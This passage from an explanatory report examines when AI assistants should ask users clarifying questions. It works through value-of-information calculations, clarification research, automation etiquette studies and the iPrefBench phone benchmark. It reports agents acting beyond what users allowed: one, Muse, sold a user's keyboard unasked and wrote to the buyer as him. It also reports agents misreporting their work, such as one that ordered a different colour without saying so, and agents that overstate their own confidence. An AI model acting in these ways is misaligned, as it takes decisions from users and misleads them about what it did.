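In the second task, the assistant is about to book a café near the office. Booking the right café gains the user 3 minutes, booking the wrong one loses 3, and asking still takes 2. Acting is now worth 6p − 3 minutes and asking 3p − 2. Asking beats doing nothing only when p is above 0.67, but acting beats asking whenever p is above 0.33, so asking is never the best choice.

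| Chance the guess is right | Dentist: act | Dentist: ask | Best choice | Café: act | Café: ask | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −12.5 | −1 | Do nothing | −2.4 | −1.7 | Do nothing |
| 0.4 | −5 | 2 | Ask | −0.6 | −0.8 | Do nothing |
| 0.7 | 2.5 | 5 | Ask | 1.2 | 0.1 | Act |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 7 | Act | 2.4 | 0.7 | Act |

At p = 0.7, the assistant should book the café without asking, although it will choose the wrong one 30% of the time. The user may well conclude from these mistakes that the assistant doesn't understand them, but asking every time would leave them worse off by about a minute per booking.

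This is another reason everyday tasks might expose more misread intent. An assistant that follows the rule moves the dentist's appointment without asking only if it is at least 87% sure, so at most 13% of those moves should be wrong. It books the café without asking whenever it is more than 50% sure, so up to half of those bookings could be wrong. Users would see more wrong guesses in small tasks even if the assistant understood both kinds of task equally well.

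The result for the café depends on the type of question. A yes-or-no question such as "Shall I book the Thai place?" can rule out a wrong guess but doesn't supply a better one. If the assistant instead asks "Which café?" and the user names the right one, asking is worth 3 − 2 = 1 minute whatever the value of p, and is the best choice whenever p is below 0.67. At p = 0.7, acting is still better, but only slightly. An open question may take longer to answer, which would reduce its advantage.

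Making a mistake easier to undo also reduces the need to ask. Suppose the dentist lets patients restore a moved appointment at no charge, so that a wrong move wastes 3 minutes instead of 15. Acting is then worth 13p − 3 minutes, and asking is best only when p is between 0.20 and 0.33. At p = 0.7, the assistant should now move the appointment without asking.

### One answer, ten lunches

A question can be worth asking if its answer applies many times. If one two-minute answer settles ten café bookings, the user spends 0.2 minutes per booking. Asking is then worth 3p − 0.2 minutes per booking and is the best choice when p is between about 0.07 and 0.93.

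Kapoor and Horvitz, in *Principles of Lifelong Learning for Predictive User Modeling* (2007), use this idea to decide when a program should ask for information that will improve its later decisions. Their program, BusyBody, learns when a user can be interrupted by occasionally asking whether the user is busy. The value of asking over the next k cases is

value = k × (expected gain per case) − cost of asking

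If k is large, the program asks many questions early on, because it has plenty of time to use the answers. If k is small, it asks very few. For the café at p = 0.7, knowing the answer raises the expected value of a booking from 1.2 minutes to 2.1, a gain of 0.9. A two-minute question therefore saves more time than it takes if the answer is used for at least three bookings.

This makes it worth asking about standing preferences, such as whether the user minds noise or will eat at a shared table. It doesn't help with details that apply to one occasion only. The answer to "Will this lunch run long?" is of little use in planning the next lunch, so the question has to be worth the interruption for this lunch alone. The assistant also can't infer many of these details from past behaviour, as with the long lunch in the week Dana lost her job. So when the stakes are low, it often has to guess the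 details it has least evidence about.

Even a standing preference may not hold across ten cases. Kapoor and Horvitz assume that the user's habits are stable, though they base their estimates on recent activity in case those habits change. CAP's users did change their habits when a new semester began. A stable preference can also have unstated exceptions.

The ten-booking calculation also assumes that an assistant that guesses wrong keeps making the same mistake. Suppose instead that the user corrects a wrong café at once and the assistant remembers. At p = 0.7, guessing first saves an average of 1.2 minutes on the first booking and 2.1 on each of the other nine, for a total of 20.1. Asking first saves 10 × 2.1 − 2 = 19. Guessing saves slightly more because a wrong guess happens only 30% of the time and loses 3 minutes, whereas the question always takes 2. But this works only if the user reports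 the mistake, since the assistant may learn nothing if they quietly rebook the table themselves.

### What an answer is worth

Decision theorists call the benefit of a question the *value of information*: the expected improvement in the outcome from learning the answer before acting. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Manuel Cherep, Pattie Maes (who worked on the 1993 calendar agent) and Nikhil Singh write it as

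V(a | h) = Eₒ[ maxᵧ E[U(y) | h, a, o] ] − maxᵧ E[U(y) | h]

Here h is the conversation so far, a is a possible question, o is the user's answer and y is an outcome the assistant could produce. U(y) is how much the user values that outcome, and E is an average over what the assistant doesn't know. The first term is the value of the best outcome the assistant can choose after hearing the answer, averaged over the possible answers. The second is the value of the best outcome it can choose now.

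At p = 0.7, the value of information is 7 − 2.5 = 4.5 minutes for the dentist and 2.1 − 1.2 = 0.9 minutes for the café. Asking takes 2 minutes in both cases, so only the dentist question is worth asking.

A question is useful only if its answer could change what the assistant does. If the user has nothing planned after lunch, the assistant can book the table without asking whether lunch will take one hour or two. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a test that includes meeting scheduling. The assistant should act if one action suits every preference the user might have. It should ask if each possible preference can be met but no single action suits them all. If the request is impossible, it should propose the smallest permitted change to the conditions. Li and colleagues found that an assistant can choose correctly among these options and still ask a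 useless question or propose an unworkable change.

Their rule is stricter than one that weighs the burden of asking against the harm of a wrong guess. If a user might want either Thai or Italian food, no single café fits both possibilities, so their rule requires the assistant to ask, even if it is nearly certain of the answer and a mistake would hardly matter. This is sensible in a test of logical reasoning, but an assistant that chose lunch this way would be tiresome because it would ask unnecessary questions.

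*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does account for the burden of asking. In its method, a language model lists what the user might want, estimates the probability of each possibility, and simulates answers to several questions to estimate how much each question would help. The method subtracts a penalty for asking from that benefit, then asks the user the best question, or acts if no question is worth asking. The paper tests this on guessing games, medical diagnosis, a choice among three flights, and online shopping requests with details removed. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions.

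The exceptions matter for everyday tasks, because the method did worse when the penalty for asking was high. On a mixture of animal guessing and diagnosis, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, it scored 5.01 when each question deducted 0.05 points, against 3.65 for the best alternative. With a penalty of 0.10, it scored 1.38 and the best alternative scored 2.28. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, although never asking would have scored 0, so its questions lost more points than they gained, which the calculation should prevent. Gemini 2.5 Flash is an old model, and newer ones may estimate the value of a question better.

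An assistant can also undervalue some questions if it judges each one separately. The answer to "Is this a business lunch?" doesn't settle which restaurant to choose, but it helps the assistant decide which questions to ask next and how careful to be about the calendar entry.

### Training an assistant to ask

An assistant rarely knows in advance which missing detail matters most. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* trained an assistant to predict this. It used image generation as the test case because the researchers could start from very detailed written descriptions of photographs, remove some details, and know exactly what was missing.

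The training had four steps:

1. A language model split each description into at least 20 separate details and gave each one an importance weight and a yes-or-no check, such as "Is the car red?"
2. The researchers hid up to 15 of these details, with the important ones more likely to be hidden, and a model rewrote the rest as an ordinary request.
3. The assistant, a small open model called Qwen3-8B, asked one question for each hidden detail. A second language model played a user who knew the full description but answered only what the assistant asked.
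4. The assistant wrote its own description of the image. A third model checked which hidden details it contained, and the assistant's reward was the share it had recovered.

For each request, the assistant made 32 attempts, and training reinforced those that recovered more details than average. Most attempts included the details that the assistant could guess from the request, so it gained little by guessing them. It did better by asking questions that revealed details it could not guess.

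On 78 new descriptions, with a simulated user who answered every question, the assistant recovered 27.7% of the hidden details before training and 78.2% after. When it could not ask questions, it recovered 14.8% before training and 13.6% after, so the training had improved its questions rather than its guesses.

The training did not teach the assistant when to stop asking questions. When the assistant could decide how many to ask, it asked fewer and recovered fewer details. This is not surprising, because the reward counted recovered details but did not penalize taking up the user's time. A version trained with simulated users who might stop answering at any moment did no better with impatient users than the version trained with patient ones.

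The researchers then ran a preregistered study, publishing their plan beforehand. They analysed 456 sessions by 76 people, each of whom used the trained assistant three times and the untrained one three times. In each session, a participant looked at a photograph, wrote a request for an image that matched it, and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked.

| Average per session | Untrained | Trained |
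|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Improvement in the description's similarity to the reference | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Improvement in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.009 | 0.016 |

Participants answered about two fewer questions and finished about a minute and a half sooner, and their images matched the photographs better. But the questions were about 21 words longer and the answers about 17 words longer, so the number of questions is a poor measure of how much work an assistant makes for its user. The gains in similarity were small on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and participants weren't asked whether they were more satisfied.

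These results show that an assistant can learn from simulated users to ask real people better questions, but they are weaker evidence about tasks like arranging lunch. Participants could look at the photograph whenever they needed an answer, but a person arranging lunch has no picture of the right result. The typical participant also began with a 74-word request, ten times as long as the request about Dana. Even with the trained assistant, a session took over seven minutes, which is longer than it takes to book a table by hand.

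### Where the numbers come from

These calculations need a probability, a set of costs and a user who can answer, and an assistant may lack any of them.

AI agents tend to overestimate how likely they are to be right. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' stated confidence was consistently higher than their success rate under all three methods it compared. Its explanation is that agents tend to justify an action they have settled on rather than criticise it. The confidence scores still helped separate likely successes from likely failures, but a developer would have to adjust them against real results before using them as probabilities.

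Suppose the assistant estimates a 90% chance that its guess about the dentist is right, when the true chance is 70%. It moves the appointment without asking and gains an average of 2.5 minutes, when asking would have gained 5. The same error does no harm with the café, because acting without asking is the best choice at both 70% and 90%.

Overestimating reliability also leads to too little checking. In an experiment by Lijo, an AI reviewer checked briefs drafted by another AI, each containing nine figures. When Lijo told it that the drafts had ten times fewer errors than they did, it checked seven fewer figures per brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when it had the true error rate. Lijo tested only AI reviewers, so people may behave differently.

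Users can learn an assistant's true error rate by tracking its mistakes, but everyday tasks may not come up often enough. In the booking example, checking stops being worthwhile once the error rate is below 3.6%. By Lijo's formula, a user would need to check 83 bookings in a row without finding a mistake to be 95% confident that the rate is that low. At one booking a week, that takes more than a year and a half, and the company has probably replaced the model by then.

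The time lost is uncertain too, and small changes in it can reverse the result. A question about the café is never worth asking if it takes 2 minutes. If it takes 1 minute, asking is the best choice when p is between 0.33 and 0.67. At p = 0.7, asking is worthwhile if it takes less than 54 seconds, which is plenty of time to tap "Thai" on a phone. Dong and colleagues assign the same penalty to every question, and acknowledge that this simplifies the mental effort involved. The burden on real users depends largely on what a question interrupts, which researchers have measured.

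Some losses are hard to measure in minutes. Robb's conversation with the stranger at the door may have been short, but its length is a poor measure of what went wrong. The utilities in LookOut also cover only the user's gains and losses, while a badly arranged meeting wastes other people's time.

The calculations for the dentist and the café assume that the user's answer is correct. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper about how assistants should update what they remember about a user, gives each question a fixed cost and allows for wrong answers. It proves that asking can improve on any rule that never asks, but warns that the proof is not evidence of how accurate people's answers are.

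Wrong answers quickly make questions less useful. Suppose the user gives the wrong answer about the dentist 10% of the time and the assistant always acts on the answer. Asking is then worth 10.5p − 3.5 and is the best choice only when p is between 0.33 and 0.79, rather than between 0.20 and 0.87. If a third of the answers are wrong, asking is never best. Few people would be wrong that often about their own dentist, but someone who hasn't formed a preference, like the first-time buyer of hiking boots, could easily be.

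## How people take interruptions, questions and confirmations

A two-minute question can annoy a user who is writing a speech but suit one who is already looking at the calendar. Researchers use the term *automation etiquette* for an automated system's manners, meaning when it interrupts, how it asks and whether it defers. The term covers more than politeness. A pilot may prefer a curt warning to a polite one, because pilots expect curt warnings from a colleague.

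### Lessons from helicopter crews

The idea owes most to Christopher Miller, who worked at Honeywell on software to help military pilots. Miller later recalled that the adaptive interfaces of the time "all too often behaved like little children". They interrupted people to demonstrate their features, and kept doing so long after it was useful. Pilots also found that early versions of Miller's own project, the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate for helicopter crews, offered help far too readily. Horvitz, who modeled LookOut on a courteous butler, had raised a similar concern a year earlier.

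In *Rules of Etiquette, or How a Mannerly AUI should Comport Itself*, Miller (2000) proposed ten rules for adaptive user interfaces (AUIs) as a starting point for discussion. Four concern mistakes. A program should do many things right for every error, make its errors very easy to override, get out of the way when the user corrects it, and not make the same mistake twice. Other rules concern when to interrupt. A program shouldn't do something just because it can, or tell people what they already know. It should also be able to explain what it is doing and why.

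Miller drew partly on an earlier aid for fighter pilots. Its developers had reduced their own ten commandments to two: the pilot is always in charge, and controlling the aid must take less effort than the aid saves. The second applies equally to delegating a restaurant booking.

Helicopter crews spent nearly a third of their time discussing their intentions and plans, so Miller's team gave the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate a simple way to declare its intent and take instruction. Miller thinks this somewhat improved how well crew and machine performed together, and improved the crews' acceptance of the machine more. Funk and Miller argue in *User Acceptance and Plan Recognition* that even perfect inference of a user's intent might not be enough, because people may not fully trust an aid even when it is correct.

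An assistant arranging lunch with Dana could tell the user, "I'm treating this as a business lunch." A user who agrees can ignore the message, so it usually takes less of their time than a question would. It also lets the user correct a wrong guess, which would affect half the other details.

### A patient aid and an accurate one

The best-known experiment on automation etiquette appears in *Trust and Etiquette in High-Criticality Automated Systems*, one of a group of articles on the subject that the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM* published in 2004. Raja Parasuraman and Miller had sixteen people, some of them pilots, work on a simulated flight with an automated aid that helped them diagnose engine faults.

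They varied whether the aid's advice was right 80% or 60% of the time and whether its manner was patient or rude. The rude version interrupted with recommendations and asked questions impatiently.

People diagnosed faults better and trusted an automated aid more when it was patient. In *The Impact of Automation Etiquette on User Performance and Trust* (Guyton, 2021), people with a patient aid that was right 60% of the time performed nearly as well as people with a rude aid that was right 80% of the time. Miller reports in *Symposia Reports* (Ohsawa, McBurney and Parsons, 2003) that people used and trusted a polite but inaccurate aid about as much as a rude but accurate one.

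In 100 pieces of advice, the well-mannered aid would be wrong 40 times and the ill-mannered one 20 times, so good manners made up for twice as many mistakes. The benefit was partly practical. Advice that arrives in the middle of another check makes the work harder, so people who worked better with the patient aid had not been fooled by its manners.

The effect on trust is more worrying, because trust determines how carefully people check. In the previous section's restaurant example, checking was worthwhile only if the user expected more than 3.6% of bookings to be wrong. Suppose an assistant is wrong 10% of the time, but its considerate manner leads the user to guess 3%. The user will stop checking and miss every mistake, although spending a minute on each booking would have caught most of them. Bad manners can have the opposite effect and lead people to ignore good advice.

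This risk may be greater with language models than with the cockpit aid. A human secretary who always interrupts at a good moment and phrases things tactfully is probably careful about bookings too. But a language model can write tactful messages even when it has misunderstood the request, so its tact is poor evidence of its accuracy.

Sixteen participants are too few to measure how much inaccuracy good manners can make up for. Their task was also demanding, a mistake in it would be serious on a real flight, and the experiment had no low-stakes condition.

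### Taxis and battlefields

Guyton tried to fill that gap in a thesis at Clemson University, a version of which appeared in 2024 as *The role of automation etiquette and task-criticality on performance*. Guyton analysed data from 204 students, who worked online with an aid that, unlike a chatbot, had almost no human features. Half played a taxi dispatcher and had ten seconds to match the closest taxi and customer. The other half played a military commander and matched friendly units with enemy ones. The two tasks were otherwise the same.

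Each student did four blocks of fifty rounds. In two blocks, the aid listed possible pairs and distances in random order, and in the other two it ranked the pairs from best to worst. Its calculations were right 80% of the time in one block of each kind and 60% in the other.

Etiquette varied in the feedback after each round. Courteous feedback was something like "great job, you matched the best pair, keep it up" for a correct match, and an apology and encouragement for an error. Rude feedback was "correct answer" for a correct match, and a red message such as "you are wrong, you cost the company the fare" for an error.

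| Share of matches that were correct | Courteous feedback | Rude feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi version | 64.3% | 68.9% |
| Battlefield version | 65.6% | 65.3% |

The students who dispatched taxis did better with the rude feedback, although Guyton had predicted that courtesy would improve performance. In the battlefield version, tone did not affect accuracy. The 2024 paper concludes that etiquette influenced performance and confidence more when the task was less critical. It attributes the better scores to people relying more on the rude aid, which helped them most when the aid ranked the pairs and was right 80% of the time. The rude feedback also made the work feel more demanding and left people less confident that they could manage without the aid.

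Overall trust hardly varied. On a scale with a maximum of 400, all four groups averaged between 222 and 225.

This is the closest test of whether the cockpit result applies to errands, and it appears to contradict that result, but Guyton tested something different. Parasuraman and Miller varied when and how the aid interrupted people's work, whereas the Clemson feedback came after each round. The rude messages were also shorter and used red for errors, so people may have absorbed them faster.

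The division into low and high stakes was weak too. Students rated the task's importance at 13.9 out of 21 in the taxi version and 14.8 in the battlefield version, a small difference given that the stakes were a lost fare in one and lost troops in the other. In the taxi version, etiquette accounted for only about 2% of the variation in accuracy. The statistics also appear to count each student's four blocks as separate observations, which makes a difference between groups look more certain than it is.

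Another reason not to build a rude assistant is that a user who delegates an errand is judging the assistant's work and has no score to improve. A sharp remark may have kept people alert in the Clemson task, but there the machine was judging them on their own work.

### How much politeness a question needs

The linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson developed the most influential account of why people phrase requests as they do. In their theory, everybody has two kinds of *face*. *Negative face* is the wish to act without interference, and *positive face* is the wish for other people's approval. An interruption threatens both, because it takes someone's attention and suggests that the speaker doesn't care what that person was doing.

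How serious the threat is depends on three quantities:

W = D + P + R

D is the social distance between speaker and listener, P is the listener's power over the speaker, and R is the size of the imposition. As W grows, a speaker moves from plain speech to friendly language, then to formal and apologetic language, then to hints. If W is large enough, the speaker says nothing.

Suppose an assistant needs to know whether it may move a dentist appointment. The user's power is high, since they can uninstall the program. Distance is high in the first week and should shrink with use. The imposition depends mostly on what the user is doing. Someone already looking at next week's calendar will hardly mind "Shall I move the dentist?", and an apology would only make the question longer. If the user is giving a presentation, the imposition is large however the assistant phrases the question, so the assistant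 should ask later.

Hints work poorly for an assistant. "You have a dentist's appointment at one" is less direct than a question, but the user has to work out that they are supposed to answer.

A needless confirmation also threatens positive face, because it implies that users did not express themselves clearly. The woman with the flat tyre took her colleague's question this way. The shopping models that repeatedly asked people to confirm things they had already made clear were making this mistake. A confirmation before an expensive or irreversible step is easier to accept, because it leaves the decision with the user and the stakes explain why the assistant is asking.

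D and P change when the assistant writes to someone else. If it asks the director to move a meeting, the director's power over the user matters, and a request from a program may seem like a further imposition. This fits how Cal's users typically kept the assistant out of meetings with people senior to them.

### Does polite wording help?

Researchers disagree about whether politeness theory applies to machines. Daniel McFarlane, who studies interruptions, argued that politeness is irrelevant to interface design because computers have no face and people have no need for a computer's approval. But Clifford Nass and colleagues found that people rate a computer's performance more kindly when they answer on that computer than when they answer on another computer or a paper form. That experiment shows people being polite to computers, but it doesn't show how they respond when a computer is polite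 to them.

*System-initiated digressive proposals in automated human–computer telephone dialogues* (Wilkie, Jack and Littlewood, 2005) tested interruptions on 111 members of the public in Edinburgh. Participants called an automated bank line to check the balance of a fictitious account. On the third call, the system interrupted most of them to offer a savings account, in one of three styles. The familiar style began "I know you won't mind me cutting in", the apologetic style "I'm very sorry to interrupt", and the blunt style "I'm interrupting to inform you". A fourth group heard no offer.

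| Style | Length of the offer | Rating of the service before (out of 7) | Rating after | Callers who got their balance on that call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interruption | – | 5.71 | 5.72 | 96% |
| Familiar | 30 seconds | 5.56 | 4.94 | 90% |
| Apologetic | 31 seconds | 5.79 | 5.10 | 100% |
| Blunt | 18 seconds | 5.72 | 4.83 | 76% |

All three interruptions lowered people's opinion of the service, and the differences between the styles were too small to rule out chance. People calling to check their balance found the service more frustrating and felt less in control of it. Seven of the 29 who heard the blunt offer never got their balance, because the system then asked whether they would like another service, they said no, and the call ended.

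Participants later heard all three styles. Two thirds thought the apologetic one was the most polite, but 54% preferred the blunt one, mainly because it was short. Only 11% preferred the familiar one. Nearly half called it the least polite, and many found its opening presumptuous. An assistant that begins a question with "I know you'll want to hear this!" risks the same reaction.

The fourth group, who had heard the offers only over loudspeakers, judged them differently. Half preferred the apologetic version and 38% the blunt one. A company that chooses its assistant's wording by asking people which sentence sounds nicest may therefore choose one that users dislike when the assistant interrupts them.

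A clarifying question about a lunch the user has requested is much more relevant to them than these sales offers were, so the size of the drop in ratings is weak evidence about how people take such questions. An earlier experiment by Wilkie and colleagues found that a short, low-key message about overdrafts, which opened with words like "You might like to know", did not lower ratings. That message offered a different product, so the softer opening may not be the reason. The bank study does give good reason to doubt that apologizing makes an unwanted interruption acceptable. Wilkie and colleagues cite a similar result for error messages in a library search program, where courtesy did not reduce people's irritation.

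### The paperclip

Microsoft's Office Assistant is the most famous example of intrusive help with low-stakes tasks. Its default character, a cartoon paperclip known as Clippy, offered unrequested advice to people writing documents. The assistant was part of Microsoft Office from 1996 to 2006. *Intelligent Failures* (Baym, Shifman and colleagues, 2019) describes it as the original digital assistant to use natural language, but one that fell critically short in its ability to assist. Many people hated Clippy, even though its offers took only a moment to ignore and its bad suggestions did little damage.

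According to The Harvard Crimson's *What Not to Do With a Paper Clip*, Stanford undergraduate Luke Swartz interviewed Microsoft Word users and ran an experiment with different on-screen helpers to learn whether such helpers were a bad idea or Microsoft had only carried the idea out badly. His thesis, *Why People Hate the Paperclip*, calls the Office Assistant "almost a textbook case of what not to do". Swartz found that people's responses depended on what they or the system called the helper, whether it looked like a character, and whether it followed ordinary social etiquette.

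These features also affect what people expect. The Ladders, a careers site, quotes Swartz's argument that users of a humanlike interface "will expect more from the interface than it is capable of". Current assistants can do far more than Clippy, but they can still raise false expectations. Matt Robb, for example, wrongly believed that Muse would check before agreeing to a sale.

People can dislike humanlike help even when it works. Mental Floss' *Study Investigates Why We Hate Digital Assistants Like Clippy* reports an experiment in which people enjoyed a computer game less when their helper had humanlike features. The humanlike helper made them feel less in charge of the game, whereas people treated a faceless helper as a tool.

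Control is also central to the definition of politeness that Brian Whitworth, who studies social computing, proposed for software. Polite software offers control of the interaction to the other party. A pop-up window is impolite on this view, even if its wording is gracious, because it takes over the screen before the user has agreed. Whitworth derives four requirements:

1. Respect the user's choices.
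2. Disclose yourself, so that people know which program is acting.
3. Offer useful choices.
4. Remember past choices.

An offer of help that keeps reappearing after the user has dismissed it violates the first and fourth. A question such as "How would you like me to proceed?" fails the third because it leaves the user to solve the problem without any options to choose from.

Muse violated the first two requirements when it sold Robb's keyboard without giving him a say and wrote to the buyer as if it were Robb. But it followed the fourth too closely, because it applied his old "always allow" to a situation he hadn't had in mind. People who see many prompts also tend to approve them by habit, so an assistant needs to remember what a choice was about as well as what the user chose.

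### When to break in

An interruption can disrupt work for much longer than it takes to handle. In a study published in 2007, Shamsi Iqbal and Eric Horvitz logged 27 people's computer use for two weeks. When an email or message alert drew people away from a task, they spent an average of nearly ten minutes on the diversion, and another ten to fifteen minutes before they were working steadily on the original task again. The alerts did not cause all of this delay, since people often looked at other things while they were away from the task.

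In a 2008 laboratory study, Gloria Mark and colleagues found a different kind of harm. People who were interrupted while answering email finished sooner than people who weren't, and did the work just as well. They made up for the interruptions by working faster, but with more stress, frustration and effort, so the interruptions would look beneficial if only time were measured.

A badly timed question can take more of the user's time than it saves. In the dentist example, when the assistant was 70% sure of its guess, the user's answer was worth 4.5 minutes and took 2 minutes to give. If the interruption also loses the user more than 2.5 minutes of concentration, the assistant would do better to guess than to ask at once.

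An assistant can often wait to ask a question instead of asking immediately or deciding alone. A question about next Thursday's appointment can stay in a list until the user next opens the calendar, when it will interrupt very little. If a restaurant will hold a table for only five minutes, the assistant must ask now or decide alone. An assistant should therefore consider how soon it needs the answer as well as how serious a mistake would be. In the cockpit experiment, the aid had to give its advice while people were busy, but few errands require this.

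The findings about timing are the most likely to carry over to current assistants, because they depend on human attention, which has not changed since 2004. The advice to keep questions short and avoid false familiarity is reasonable but rests partly on reactions to a sales pitch. A considerate assistant might win more trust for its restaurant bookings than its accuracy deserves, but this is an extrapolation from sixteen people diagnosing engine faults, and tone made no difference to overall trust in the taxi task. Developers should still take the possibility seriously, since users who trust an assistant too much are unlikely to notice and complain.

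More recent evidence about questions from AI models does not settle how people react to being interrupted. People in the image study described in the previous section had set aside time to answer questions, so the assistant was not interrupting them. A user who has asked an assistant to arrange a lunch and then gone into a meeting may find even one question too many.

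## How well current agents infer preferences and ask for what they lack

Current AI agents rarely ask users too many questions. In *iPrefBench*, the phone benchmark that the terms "inferable" and "ask-only" come from, even the agent that asked the most questions averaged only about one for every three tasks, though more than half of the tasks contained a detail that only the user knew.

### A phone that belongs to Jordan Avery

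Researchers at Ohio State University and Apple published the benchmark in October 2026. They built a simulated iPhone with 26 imitation apps and filled it with records from the life of a fictional owner, Jordan Avery. Before each task, the agent reads a log of 3,051 events on the phone, such as a $300 transfer to savings or a friend's message about a monthly brunch. It then operates the phone by tapping, typing and swiping, and can send Avery a question at any point. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, plays Avery and answers only what the agent asks.

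Each of the 130 tasks leaves something out. If Avery says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", past reservations show which restaurant to book, but only Avery can supply the time and the number of people. The agent is instructed to settle what it can from the log and ask about anything important that it can't, so it doesn't have to work out for itself that asking is allowed.

Agents receive three separate scores. The action score shows whether the agent carried out the required operations, such as making a reservation. The personalisation score shows whether it chose the right restaurant, time and party size. The third score is for full success, which requires every action and choice to be right.

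Questions get their own scores, because an agent could reach the right result by luck or by asking about everything:

recall = ask-only details the agent asked about / all ask-only details

precision = ask-only details the agent asked about / all requests for information it made

Suppose the agent asks Avery for the time and the name of the usual restaurant, but not for the party size. It asked for one of the two ask-only details, so its recall is 50%. One of its two requests was necessary, so its precision is also 50%. If it then asks for the time again, its precision falls to 33%.

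| Agent (all figures in %) | Actions | Personal choices | Inferable choices | Ask-only choices | Full success | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.6 | 69.4 | 76.3 | 51.3 | 47.7 | 44.2 | 65.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.1 | 64.8 | 74.2 | 41.5 | 39.2 | 25.7 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.6 | 60.9 | 69.2 | 40.1 | 36.2 | 23.9 | 77.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 85.8 | 63.9 | 73.0 | 39.3 | 36.2 | 15.9 | 75.0 |
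| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 77.6 | 58.6 | 67.8 | 33.2 | 31.5 | 25.7 | 60.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.6 | 55.1 | 67.5 | 21.1 | 30.0 | 10.6 | 70.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.5 | 54.4 | 62.1 | 29.4 | 26.2 | 21.2 | 70.6 |

Every agent was much better at operating the phone than at making Avery's choices, and did worse on ask-only choices than on inferable ones. Claude Opus 5 asked about the largest share of ask-only details, but that share was still less than half.

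Full success is a harsh measure, though. An agent that books the right restaurant at the right hour but the wrong kind of seat fails the task. A task has about five criteria on average, so an agent that met each one 86% of the time, independently of the others, would fully succeed less than half the time.

Some guesses were also correct. Kimi K3 asked about only 16% of the ask-only details but got 39% of the ask-only choices right. The two figures are averaged differently, so the gap between them is approximate, but it is too large for questions alone to explain the correct choices.

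### Four ways of getting Avery wrong

To find out why agents failed, the researchers read all 79 failed runs by Claude Sonnet 5 and all 96 by Qwen3.8-27B. At least 84% of each agent's failures included a mistake about what Avery wanted. They sorted these mistakes by where the missing detail should have come from and whether the agent noticed it was missing.

- **Silent guess.** The agent notices that an ask-only detail is open and fills it in without asking. Avery wanted a ride with friends, and the agent assumed a group of at most four. There were five of them, so the car was one seat short.
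- **Silent default.** The agent never notices that an ask-only detail is open. Avery asked for a round trip for a few days without giving dates, and the agent accepted the dates that the airline app had already filled in.
- **Missed inference.** The agent never considers a preference that the log would have revealed. Avery always chooses a type of seat when booking a restaurant, and sits at the bar in Japanese places like the one the agent picked. The agent left the seating field at "No Preference".
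- **Wrong inference.** The agent consults the log and draws the wrong conclusion. Asked to record Avery's "usual morning workout", it found many morning runs and started recording a run. Avery had switched to cycling about a month earlier.

The two silent errors need different remedies. A program like LookOut, which weighs the benefit of asking against the interruption, could prevent a silent guess, because the agent has already identified something to ask about. No threshold can prevent a silent default, because the agent never estimates how likely the dates are to be right. It first needs a way to list the choices it is making.

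Better judgment about when to ask would still help. Qwen3.8-27B often considered in its written reasoning whether to ask, then decided to guess. When agents did ask, a language model that graded their messages rated nearly all of them specific and easy to answer, although agents sometimes failed to list options visible on the screen.

Agents asked more readily when something blocked them. In 13 tasks, the researchers made Avery's preferred option unavailable. The agents asked 2.3 times as many questions in those tasks as in the benchmark overall, and all seven did better on ask-only choices. Even so, when one agent couldn't get Avery's usual tumbler in cream, it ordered Rose Quartz and reported the reorder without mentioning the colour. Avery would have accepted black. Another agent searched for an unavailable ribeye steak in ten different ways until it ran out of steps, though Avery would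 have been happy with a New York strip.

### Making agents ask, and telling them more

The researchers tried to fix this by having the agent read the task and the log, list the details it couldn't settle, and ask Avery about each one before it used the phone.

| | Claude Sonnet 5, normal | With question phase | Qwen3.8-27B, normal | With question phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full success | 39.2% | 53.8% | 26.2% | 35.4% |
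| Inferable choices right | 74.2% | 73.9% | 62.1% | 66.0% |
| Ask-only choices right | 41.5% | 82.0% | 29.4% | 65.0% |
| Recall | 25.7% | 85.0% | 21.2% | 69.0% |
| Precision | 60.4% | 42.5% | 70.6% | 60.9% |
| Questions per task | 0.24 | 1.37 | 0.21 | 0.84 |

With the question phase, Claude Sonnet 5 scored higher than the stronger Claude Opus 5 did in the normal setup. But more than half of Sonnet's requests were now unnecessary, because the answer was in the log, the detail was irrelevant, or it had already asked.

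Whether the extra questions are worthwhile depends on the task. Claude Sonnet 5 asked about 113 more questions per hundred tasks and fully succeeded on about 15 more of them, or nearly eight extra questions for each extra success. Those eight questions would take under three minutes at twenty seconds each, which is worthwhile for a flight, but about a quarter of an hour at two minutes each, which is too long for a café booking. This calculation slightly understates the benefit of the question phase, which also improved many tasks that still fell short of full success.

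The phase also changed which choices were harder. Claude Sonnet 5 now got more of the ask-only choices right than the inferable ones, so a large share of its remaining errors came from not reading the log properly.

Giving agents more of the log helped only with inference. Qwen3.8-27B got 35% of inferable choices right with no log and 63% with the 50 events most relevant to the task, but the full log added nothing more. Its score on ask-only choices barely moved. Longer logs made agents ask fewer needless questions, but Qwen3.8-27B also asked about fewer of the details it needed, with recall falling from 33.6% to 21.2%. This may be because a long history contains a plausible precedent for almost anything, including things it can't settle. If four earlier lunches with Dana each lasted an hour, an agent could easily assume that the fifth will too.

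### Is missing information the whole problem?

Other benchmarks help separate not knowing what the user wants from failing to act on it. *KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared clear and vague requests on a simulated Android phone with four invented owners: a researcher, a developer, a student and a grandmother. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 94.4% of the easier clear tasks and 70.8% of the harder ones. It fully completed 44.2% of the vague tasks, such as ordering lunch, which depended on the owner's preferences. Its average score on those tasks was nearly 0.8 out of 1, so many failures were near misses.

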